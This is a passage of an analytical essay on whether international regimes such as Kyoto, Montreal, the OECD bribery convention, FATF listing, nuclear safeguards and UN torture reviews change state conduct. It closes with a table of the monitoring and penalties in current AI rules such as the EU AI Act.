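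It also had penalties. As UNFCCC explains, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could no longer sell emission permits. A country that emitted 10 million tonnes too much would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance.

The protocol had an enforcement branch and a formula for penalties, but a government could avoid the penalty by not accepting an allowance for the next period. In 2011, with its emissions well above its target, Canada announced that it was leaving the protocol. Japan and Russia took no target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

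Researchers disagree about whether the first period cut emissions.

- Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that a binding target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.
- Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, built synthetic controls for the major emitters with targets and found very little evidence of any reduction.
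- Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a version of the same method that treats the members as a group, and put their emissions about 7 per cent below what they would have been.
- Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, used newer methods for staggered dates and estimated a cut of about 9 per cent three years after ratification, with no clear effect from the second period.

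The three estimates all fall between 7 and 9 per cent, but the newest deserves less weight than its method suggests. Nguyen and his co-authors base it on when countries ratified the protocol, and most of the countries that ratified had no target. They count China as a member from 2002, for example, although the protocol did not require it to cut emissions. It is hard to see how ratification alone could have reduced emissions in such countries. They also write that all countries have ratified the protocol, but the United States never did.

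Almer and Winkler's disagreement with Maamoun is harder to resolve. An average over many countries can reveal an effect too small to see in any one of them, but it can also pick up something else the members shared, such as slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis. Winkler told Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* that the members seemed to have met their joint target more by coincidence, and that the target was not ambitious enough. Much of the fall in emissions since 1990 came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, before states negotiated the protocol.

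Aichele and Felbermayr found a more serious problem. They calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what people there consume:

footprint = domestic emissions + carbon in imports − carbon in exports.

Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol emitted less at home but did not shrink their carbon footprints, which include the emissions in imports and exclude those in exports. Their imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. Suppose a country emits 100 units and trades goods containing 20 units in each direction, so its footprint is 100. If it cuts its own emissions to 93 but imports goods containing 27 units, and its exports stay the same, its footprint is still 100. In related work, they found that targets raised the carbon in imports from countries without targets by about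 8 per cent, and concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

This conclusion depends on an unusual instrument, membership of the International Criminal Court, which Aichele and Felbermayr used to predict which countries would accept a Kyoto target. The court has no direct influence on emissions, but governments that favour international law may also favour climate policy, which would make the instrument invalid. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, a few months before the European Union and Japan ratified the protocol. Cheap Chinese goods would have raised the carbon in their imports even without Kyoto. Comparing them with countries without targets removes this effect only if the growth in Chinese exports affected both groups equally.

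Some of Kyoto's effect in Europe probably came from a regional regime. Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and it fines companies that fall short. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that this market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016. This was 3.8 per cent of emissions, or almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. It would be wrong to credit the whole cut to either the treaty or the EU, since the treaty set the target and the EU imposed the fines.

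### How Montreal used trade

Spray cans, refrigerators and foams once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries at first ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs, but they included the United States, France, Germany, Japan and the other main producers. Every country had ratified it by 2009.

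The treaty text, UNEP's *Article 4*, shows how the first members put pressure on the rest. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, they had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries outside it. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban those imports too. They also could not subsidise exports of equipment that would help outsiders make the chemicals. However, members could agree to exempt a country that kept to the limits without joining, so the ban targeted conduct as well as membership.

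This kind of penalty on non-members grows as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 30 million dollars a year by continuing to use CFCs and earns 50 million from exporting refrigerators. If members make up 40 per cent of its export market, staying out costs it 20 million, less than it saves. At 80 per cent, staying out costs 40 million, and the country is better off joining.

The bans also dealt with leakage, because a factory that moved to a country outside the treaty would lose its customers in member countries. Brack, who studied the trade measures, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans were mainly meant to bring countries into the treaty or to stop industry from moving outside it. Kyoto had no such bans, and Aichele and Felbermayr's result is what one would expect without them.

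Members also made joining easier. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) counts 147 members that qualified as developing countries and so got later deadlines, money and technical help. If a member breaks the rules, the others usually offer assistance first and suspend its rights only in extreme cases. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend, but it is backed by the threat of a trade penalty, which fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors.

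By 2022 the world had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty's contribution to that decline is less certain than its reputation suggests. Lundberg and his co-authors note a shortage of rigorous causal studies. Because the treaty is universal, there are no non-member states to compare with members. Downs and his co-authors pointed out that much of the early fall in emissions came before ratification. Companies had also begun to develop substitutes, which made the later cuts cheaper than anyone could safely assume for coal or oil.

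Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman studied part of this question by comparing regional trade agreements with and without a clause on ozone-depleting substances or the Montreal Protocol. Regional trade agreements tend to increase industrial output, and 44 of them include such a clause. Countries that signed agreements without one increased their use of several groups of these substances, though they generally stayed within their Montreal limits. The increase was smaller or absent among countries whose agreements had the clause. Whether the trade agreement let partners enforce the clause made no clear difference. Selection could explain some of the gap between the two groups, because governments that insist on an ozone clause may already care more about the environment.

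Monitoring has also caught at least one large breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen since about 2012, and in 2019 others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions dropped sharply after the findings became public and China acted against illegal producers, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021). Because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, stations in other countries can detect it without relying on China's own reports, which isn't possible with torture or bribery.

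The treaty did less to curb chemicals outside its limits. Lundberg and colleagues found that, as limits tightened on one group of chemicals, countries used more hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. Members did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016. They also exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, expecting that use to decline. That use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and a study described in Down To Earth estimates that the increase could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

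### Bribery and two kinds of peer review

Two treaties require governments to punish companies that bribe foreign officials. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first in 1997. A little over 40 countries have joined it, made up of the OECD's members and a few others, and they include the home countries of many of the world's largest exporters. The UN Convention against Corruption followed in 2003 and has more than 190 parties. It covers much more, including embezzlement and the return of stolen money.

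Neither treaty has a court or fines for governments, so the main difference between them is how members review one another.

| | OECD convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Experts from two member states, then the whole group | Experts from two states chosen by lot |
| Visit to the country | Standard in the later rounds | Only if the government agrees |
| Can the government block the report? | No | Its agreement is needed |
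| Publication | Full report | Summary, with the full report only if the government agrees |

OECD reviewers helped push Britain to reform its bribery law. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The OECD group sent examiners back for an extra review. In 2008 it published a report criticising Britain's outdated law and warning that British companies might face closer checks from business partners and development banks. Parliament passed a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010. British campaigners and law reformers had wanted one for years, so the reviewers were not the only cause, but they made further delay harder.

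Companies may not change their behaviour after a new law is passed. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2018) studied company behaviour using surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam. Because managers rarely admit to bribery, they used a list experiment. In a simple example, half the firms get a list of three harmless activities and say how many they did, but not which ones. The other half get the same list with bribery added. If the first group averages 1.5 activities and the second 1.7, about 20 per cent of firms paid bribes, although no individual firm has admitted it.

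Jensen and Malesky combined this with a difference-in-differences analysis. Around 2010, the OECD group began a third round of reviews, which focused on whether governments were prosecuting companies. Jensen and Malesky compared firms from countries in the convention, such as Japan and South Korea, with firms from countries outside it. As the reviews became stricter, bribery by firms from member countries fell relative to bribery by the other firms.

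This evidence is unusually direct because the convention already bound these countries before the third round. The monitoring changed while their membership did not, so the result bears more on *S*, the effect of monitoring and enforcement, than on *L*, the effect of limited membership. It also concerns company conduct, not just legislation.

The finding may not apply beyond Vietnam, since firms there may behave differently from those selling aircraft or oil equipment elsewhere. The comparison group may also have changed. If Japanese companies stop paying for permits, a rival from outside the convention may find that a bribe now wins more business. Bribery by outsiders would then rise, and the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the convention's benefit. Suppose the two groups are the same size and 20 per cent of firms in each paid bribes at first. If the share falls to 15 per cent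 among members and rises to 25 per cent among outsiders, difference-in-differences shows a benefit of 10 percentage points, although as many firms pay bribes as before.

The UN convention includes many of these outsiders, among them China and Singapore, but no comparable study shows that its reviews have changed how companies behave. That may be because the reviews are milder, or because nearly every country has joined, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

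The OECD reviews also depend on national prosecutors. The United States has long brought more foreign bribery cases than any other country. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and prosecutors resumed in June under narrower guidelines. The other members could criticise the decision but could not reverse it.

### How a list raises the cost of banking

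The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering (hiding the criminal origin of money) and the financing of terrorism. The G7 group of large economies created it in 1989. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 Recommendations through the FATF or one of its regional partner bodies. The recommendations are not legally binding.

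The FATF and its partners inspect and grade each country. Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on a public list, often called the grey list, and must agree on a plan to get off it. A shorter black list covers the worst cases, and the FATF asks other governments to protect their banks from the countries on it.

Banks do most of the enforcing for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. A small country's banks need accounts at large foreign banks to send dollars or euros abroad. Suppose a New York bank earns 50,000 dollars a year from such an account and spends 20,000 on checking the payments. Once the country is listed, regulators expect closer checks, which raise the cost to 60,000. The New York bank will raise its fees or close the account, even if no government has told it to. Importers in the small country then pay more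 for every transfer and have a reason to ask their parliament for the laws the FATF wants.

For *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) collected data on when countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF requires, to test whether listing led them to do so. After the FATF began its present system of lists in 2010, listed countries adopted such laws faster than comparable unlisted countries. Morse attributes this largely to pressure from banks and investors.

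The FATF's rule for choosing which countries to review makes the effect of listing a little easier to estimate, although listing was not random. A country generally came up for review if it got failing grades on ten or more of the 16 most important recommendations. Diplomats could not easily choose the candidates, and a country with nine failing grades probably resembled one with ten. But the FATF still decided which of these countries to list, and it could spare a government that was already passing the law. That would make listing look less effective than it is. Countries with more failing grades also had more laws left to pass, which would make listing look more effective than it is.

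Separate evidence suggests that markets react to the grey list. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. Even if the true figure is half that, the threatened loss is larger than most aid programmes. The result fits the pooled analysis by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties generally had a poor record, with trade and finance treaties the main exception.

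The FATF does not fit neatly into the two-by-two table, because its rules reach far beyond its members. Its first list, in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, none of which was then a member. They had little say in the rules they had to adopt. The FATF has since listed members too, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but never a G7 country.

Critics say that governments pass the required laws to get off the list and then do little with them. The FATF's own figures partly support this. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) says that 76 per cent of countries had adequate laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that far fewer used them effectively. Since 2013 its inspectors have graded results separately from laws, so a country can no longer do well just by passing laws.

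FATF standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify the real owner. To test compliance, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner could not be traced. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich OECD countries.

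A theory based on like-minded members would predict the opposite ranking, since rich OECD countries wrote the rules. Pressure, if it matters, would produce the ranking observed, because tax havens had been on the early list and the United States had not. But the experiment compared countries at one point in time, so tax havens may have been stricter for other reasons, such as having a large industry with a reputation to protect.

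The laws can also do harm. Banks sometimes close the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking these customers costs more than they bring in. People who depend on money from relatives abroad then lose a cheap way to receive it. Governments have also used the rules as a pretext for restricting campaign groups. Researchers who count only new laws would record these cases as successes.

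### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Nearly every state belongs, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members without weapons must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, a system called safeguards.

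The inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and has 102 left, 3 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Small plants can measure their plutonium accurately enough to detect a loss of that size, but a factory that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

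They can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The treaty provides no automatic penalty. Many governments that supply nuclear fuel and equipment sell only to countries that accept inspections.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tested whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces attempts to build nuclear weapons. Countries that never wanted these weapons had little reason not to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used each country's record of ratifying other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments, and compared members with non-members of similar willingness. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

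This removes one important source of selection, but a government may like treaties in general and still want nuclear weapons because of a dangerous neighbour. Pakistan, for example, probably sought them more because of India than because of its opinion of international law. A handful of cases can also change the result, because few countries have started a weapons programme.

The estimate also cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of pressure by the powerful states behind it. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American threats to cut off aid and trade have discouraged countries that depend on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure to give up its weapons plans. If the United States would have applied the same pressure without the treaty, the treaty's effect is smaller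 than it looks. But the treaty gave the United States a rule to cite and inspectors to check compliance, which would have been hard to replace.

Inspections have had clear failures. Iraq was an IAEA member throughout the 1980s while it built a secret nuclear programme, partly at undeclared sites that inspectors did not visit. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each government decides whether to accept it. In North Korea, inspectors' measurements did show in 1992 that the country had not declared all its plutonium. It tested a bomb in 2006 anyway, and years of Security Council sanctions have not persuaded it to give up its weapons.

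Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Both accepted full inspections, including by the IAEA, before Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They had long rejected that treaty as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, so the regional arrangement secured inspections that the universal treaty had not.

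The agency probably did not start the change, however. Both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985, and their presidents were visiting each other's nuclear sites before the end of the decade. The agency made it easier to maintain trust under later governments. It has also let both countries argue that they need not accept the Additional Protocol because their neighbour already monitors them.

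The European regime is stronger still. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, European Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material in every EU country, including France. They can act against companies directly, which the IAEA cannot. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel maker that had broken the rules under outside administration for four months. But Euratom's inspectors only check that nobody diverts material from its declared use, and the treaty does not cover military programmes. France broke none of Euratom's rules when it tested its first bomb in February 1960, two years after they took effect.

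## Whether monitoring works without penalties

Most of the regimes that seem to have changed conduct over pollution, money and nuclear material combined monitoring with a threat, such as a trade ban, a closed bank account or US pressure. This makes it hard to tell what monitoring achieves alone. If monitoring is enough, a universal treaty could do nearly as well as a regional one, because the UN can review any government, though it can rarely fine one.

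The largest pooled study of treaties suggests that monitoring isn't enough without penalties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect statistically. They combined the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies, using 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did not.

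The team then looked for design features that went with better results in those five weaker fields. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, name four: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was linked to better results. Trade and finance treaties, by contrast, worked with or without it, as Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

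### Putting torture and tariffs on one scale

One researcher scores torture from 0 to 8 and another measures sulphur in tonnes. The team's original plan, which Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, set out before the analysis, was to divide each effect by the spread of the outcome:

standardised difference = (average with the treaty − average without it) ÷ standard deviation.

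Suppose a treaty's members score 5.5 for human rights, non-members score 5 and the standard deviation is 2. The standardised difference is then 0.25. If a second treaty cuts average emissions by 25,000 tonnes and the standard deviation is 100,000 tonnes, the standardised difference is also 0.25, so the two treaties count as equally effective. By the rule of thumb in the plan, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

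In the end the team converted the results to Z-statistics:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error.

Z is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance could easily move the estimate. A Z beyond about 2 in either direction is statistically significant. Almost any published regression contains enough information to calculate Z, but it mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data. If a treaty improves conduct by 0.1 standard deviations, a comparison of 400 independent observations, half of them members, will typically give a Z of 1. The same comparison with 10,000 observations will typically give a Z of 5 for the same effect. Z is therefore a better guide to whether treaties tend to work than to how many fewer people the police torture.

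### Doubts about the result on penalties

Governments choose a treaty's design as well as whether to join it. They may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look effective when they aren't. They may also settle for a committee of experts when they can't agree on anything stronger, so committees would get the problems that governments least want to solve. One result in favour of penalties, the apparent benefit of trade agreements with hard human rights standards, disappeared when Spilker and Böhmelt accounted for this kind of selection.

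The 199 estimates also cover a small number of treaties. Estimates for the same treaty share its members and history, so together they contain much less information about treaty design than estimates for 199 separate treaties would. A single successful treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol, could therefore make penalties look useful in general. For example, if only six treaties in the weaker fields had penalties, and five had no effect while the sixth had an effect of 0.6, the average would still be 0.1.

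Poirier and Hoffman's definition of enforcement covers financial sanctions and expulsion, even if governments may never expect to face them. The European Convention on Human Rights could qualify because the Council of Europe can expel a member, but Osman Kavala remains in prison despite that threat. Counting such treaties as enforced probably makes real penalties look less effective than they are.

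Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, which looks generous. Two of the largest benefits they report for social conditions and civil liberties are for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which their sources linked to less child labour and easier migration to new members. But Chaudoin and colleagues found that membership of the same trade regime often appears to affect outcomes it shouldn't affect.

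At the other extreme, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful estimated effects. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may ratify it for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring it. But nearly every country ratified it within a few years of 1989, which left hardly any non-members for comparison, and Fariss argues that human rights monitors were becoming stricter in those years. Stricter monitoring could explain some of the apparent decline in human rights, but not the estimated rise in child labour. Averaging many studies doesn't remove an error that they all share.

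The lack of a measurable effect also doesn't prove that oversight achieves nothing. If a treaty's true effect is only as large as the standard error, the estimate will be statistically significant about one time in six. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either failed or not had enough rigorous study. They go further in their advice to policymakers, saying they think future treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

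The timing of the effects is also puzzling. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports that effects were largest when measured from the date of signature, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the date a treaty took legal force. He and Poirier infer that negotiating and signing a treaty influence governments more than the legal obligation does. However, governments usually can't impose a treaty's penalties until it is in force, so if penalties are what matters, governments must be changing their conduct in advance to avoid them. Another explanation may be that governments sign treaties when they are already reforming, as von Stein argued about the IMF.

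### The size of the negotiating forum

The pooled study also found that treaties negotiated in economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. Effects tended to shrink as the number of countries in the forum grew. Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern "suggestive". They think large forums may weaken a treaty's terms because negotiators have to satisfy everyone. Downs and his co-authors described the same trade-off between depth and participation.

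The researchers planned in advance to compare small-group treaties with UN ones. But two of them, Hoffman and Røttingen, had reviewed 90 such studies before the team published its plan, so the team was not predicting the result blind.

A treaty's subject could also produce this pattern. Economic organisations mostly negotiate about money, and UN agencies negotiate about nearly everything else. The World Trade Organization has more than 160 members, so its record is hard to attribute to a small membership. A fairer test would compare large and small forums within one field. Bribery is the closest to allowing that comparison, but only the OECD convention has a study of how companies behaved.

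Even if small forums write better treaties, more states can join those treaties later. The Montreal Protocol started with few members and became universal while keeping its trade bans. The finding on forum size therefore supports limiting who writes the rules more clearly than it supports limiting who may join.

### Repeated reports to the torture committee

Comparing members of a single treaty avoids many of these problems. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) covers 154 parties to the UN Convention against Torture between 1988 and 2014. All had accepted the same obligations, and the treaty's expert committee could not fine any of them, but it had reviewed some more often than others. In each review, a government reports on its own conduct, and the committee questions its officials in public and publishes recommendations.

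Countries with capable governments may both report more often and torture less. An ordinary regression would control for such traits, but this causes a problem when reviews repeat. Suppose the first review leads a country to set up a national human rights institution, which then reduces torture and makes a second review more likely. Controlling for the institution removes part of the first review's benefit from the estimate, while leaving it out attributes the institution's effect to the second review.

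To correct for this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated each country's chance of a review in a given year from its wealth, institutions, past conduct, earlier reviews and other factors. They then gave more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unlikely. For example, if the committee reviews 80 of 100 countries with a human rights institution and 20 of 100 without one, each reviewed country in the first group counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 countries, and each in the second as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Both groups then contribute 100 to the reviewed total. The same weighting balances the countries without a review, so the institution no longer distorts the comparison.

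Conduct was measured two years after each review, using Fariss's scores, which adjust for monitors becoming stricter over time. A score of 0 is the average, and one point is one standard deviation.

| | Estimated gain in score |
|---|---|
| A single review, compared with none that year | 0.150 (barely distinguishable from zero) |
| One more review in a country's history | 0.235 (*p* < 0.01) |
| For comparison: Ukraine, 2004 to 2005, after the Orange Revolution | 0.185 |
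| For comparison: Argentina, 2004 to 2005, during a purge of police and military leaders | 0.267 |

In some versions of the model, the effect of a single review was indistinguishable from zero. The larger estimate fits the paper's theory that the effect of reviews builds over time, as recommendations become more specific and campaigners learn to use them.

That estimate is large enough to warrant caution. If every further review added 0.235 points, three would add about 0.7, which is more than Argentina's entire gain of 0.63 points between 2004 and 2013. A part-time committee that cannot compel states seems unlikely to have had so large an effect.

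Creamer and Simmons also calculated how much hidden selection would undermine the result. It loses significance at the 5 per cent level if reviewed countries would have scored about 0.1 points higher anyway for unmeasured reasons. That is a small difference, since the table shows that a new government can bring a larger change in one year. However, countries that had never reported began with better average scores than the others, and countries with more reviews overtook them. This makes it less likely that the committee mostly reviewed countries that were good to begin with, but it doesn't rule out that countries became keener to report as they reformed.

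Creamer and Simmons found in *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) that governments are more likely to report if their neighbours do, even though the treaty is universal. Commitment to human rights and the capacity to write a report also affect whether they report.

### What people at home do with a review

A government that tortures has little reason to report it honestly. Self-reporting is also a problem in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, governments grade their own readiness for emergencies each year, and critics routinely challenge the grades as easy to manipulate, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*. Outside evaluations exist, but governments can decline them.

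The torture committee also gets information from "shadow reports", in which campaign groups give their own account. Between 2007 and 2014 it typically received more than five for each government report, and in most years local groups sent more than international ones. Creamer and Simmons found more shadow reports where torture was worse, but local groups were reluctant to write them about governments that tortured systematically, presumably because doing so was dangerous.

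A search of leading newspapers in 15 Latin American countries found that coverage of the convention and the committee rose sharply in the year of a review and stayed above its earlier level the following year. Venezuelan papers published almost nothing about the process until 2014, when the committee reviewed the country and they ran 25 articles.

The UN Committee against Torture told Chile in May 2009 that its law needed a definition of torture in line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed one that September and cited the recommendation, but the bill never left the lower house. Ten deputies introduced another bill in 2014, again citing the committee, and it became law in November 2016. Before it passed, senators removed an article banning amnesties and time limits for torture, a ban the committee had also wanted. Argentina took eight years to act on a 2004 recommendation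 to create a body that inspects prisons, and passed the law only after UN experts visited in 2012.

These cases show legislators using the committee's recommendations, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between reviews and scores, but they don't show that torture fell. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because its press and civil society made their theory plausible there, so the same process may be rare elsewhere.

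### Governments or experts as reviewers

UN members also review one another's human rights records through the Universal Periodic Review, which began after a reform of the UN's human rights bodies in 2007. Roughly every four years, each member state answers questions from other governments. Each recommendation names the country that made it. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, compared this process with review by the UN's expert committees, using 40 interviews and a survey of participating diplomats and experts.

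| | Review by governments | Review by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Most respondents thought it strong | Most thought it limited |
| Accuracy | Opinion evenly split | A large majority thought it accurate |
| Learning | Most thought it limited | A majority thought it substantial |
| Recommendations | Realistic but often vague | Specific but often too ambitious |

Diplomats told Carraro that it is harder to refuse Germany or the United States than a panel of experts. But governments are also lenient with their friends. One interviewee said that without the country names, a reader of the governments' reports on Finland and China might not be able to tell which country respected human rights more. Only 34 per cent of the 46,584 recommendations that governments had made by May 2016 called for specific action.

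Carraro concludes that experts help governments that want to improve, while pressure from other governments works better on reluctant ones. Von Staden explains the advantage of the Strasbourg system in a similar way. But the pressure Carraro describes comes through a universal body, so regional regimes are not the only ones that can provide it.

Her evidence concerns what participants believe, not what governments did, and participants tend to think well of their own work. 77 per cent of committee members but only 53 per cent of diplomats told her that the committees gave feasible recommendations to a large extent or completely. One interviewee praised North Korea for accepting more than a hundred recommendations after refusing all of them in the first round. That may be diplomatic progress, but a government risks little by accepting recommendations that nobody can enforce.

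Governments can also use one review to weaken the other. Leiden University's *When recommendations collide* explains that a government must say whether it supports each recommendation from other states, but is not given this choice for the experts' recommendations. The two sets often overlap and sometimes conflict, so a government could accept the milder version and present this as cooperation. Carraro (2025) argues that the reviews strengthen each other only if both remain credible and governments have little room for such tactics.

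### How both findings could be true

Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties by whether they provide for oversight, and Creamer and Simmons compared countries by how much oversight they received. These measures differ considerably because many parties complete few reviews. By 2014 only 53 of the 154 parties to the torture convention had completed three or more, and Somalia's first report was 26 years late at the end of 2017. If repeated review improves conduct by 0.2 standard deviations but only a third of members go through it, the average effect of having an oversight committee is about 0.07 standard deviations, which a pooled study could easily miss.

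Averages also don't show in which countries monitoring works. If it works by giving campaigners, journalists and legislators material they can use, it will do little in countries where they can't operate. Monitoring may also take two or three reviews to have any effect, but many studies estimate a treaty's effect using only the date a country joined.

Monitoring may matter in a third way, as a condition for penalties to work:

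expected penalty = chance of detection × size of the penalty.

Suppose a government gains 10 million dollars from a breach and faces a fine of 50 million if caught. If inspectors detect four breaches in ten instead of one in ten, the expected fine rises from 5 million to 20 million, and cheating no longer pays. Without a fine, better detection wouldn't change this calculation. Monitoring would therefore look useless in treaties that lack penalties, even though treaties with penalties couldn't work without it.

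Other evidence from within single regimes suggests that monitoring alone has a modest effect. Firms from member countries bribed less after peer review of bribery laws became stricter, and Inter-American hearings roughly doubled the yearly rate at which governments carried out orders. Membership stayed the same in both cases, so these comparisons are stronger evidence than the lack of an effect across very different treaties. However, journals may prefer positive results, and the benefit of the hearings soon faded. Kelley's cases are better evidence about governments that actively oppose a rule, and in those cases persuasion seldom worked until membership was also at stake.

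The torture committee could settle much of the disagreement with a lottery. It could draw lots among the 52 reports in its backlog, review 26 of the countries first and leave the rest for at least two years, which would mostly formalise an existing delay. Creamer and Simmons estimate that one more review has an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size by comparing final scores alone, researchers would need about 270 countries in each half, and there aren't that many countries. But conduct changes slowly, so they could use each country's earlier score to predict its later one. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.95, about 26 countries in each half would be enough.

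The researchers would need a measure that the review could not affect, such as interviews with recently released prisoners, because a review may bring hidden abuse to light. If the countries reviewed first improved more, including those that don't depend on foreign aid or trade, monitoring would have an effect of its own. If only governments with money at stake improved, monitoring would be useful mainly for showing donors and trading partners whom to penalise.

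## What monitoring and penalties the present AI rules carry

The European Union can fine a company that breaks its rules on AI models and make it withdraw a model from sale. None of the other main international arrangements on AI sets a material penalty.

The parts of the EU's AI Act that matter most for frontier AI directly bind any company that offers a model in the Union, wherever it is based. Treaties bind states, which must then regulate the companies under their jurisdiction. The Act can therefore impose duties on a Californian developer without the US government's consent, but it does not oblige that government to do anything.

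| | Whom it binds | What they report | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Technical documents, risk assessments, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible loss of the EU market | Companies that stay out of the EU market |
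| Council of Europe AI convention (2024), not in force in late October 2026 | States that ratify it, and the EU | What they have done to apply it | The other parties, and an overseer in each country | No material penalty | China, Russia and other states that have not signed; signatories that have not ratified |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None | No state is excluded |
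| G7 reporting framework (2025), run by the OECD | Nobody | Companies volunteer answers about how they manage risks | Nobody audits the answers | None | Companies that do not volunteer |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | No known legal obligations | AI incidents | No known arrangement | None known | All other states |

### What the AI Act requires of developers

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

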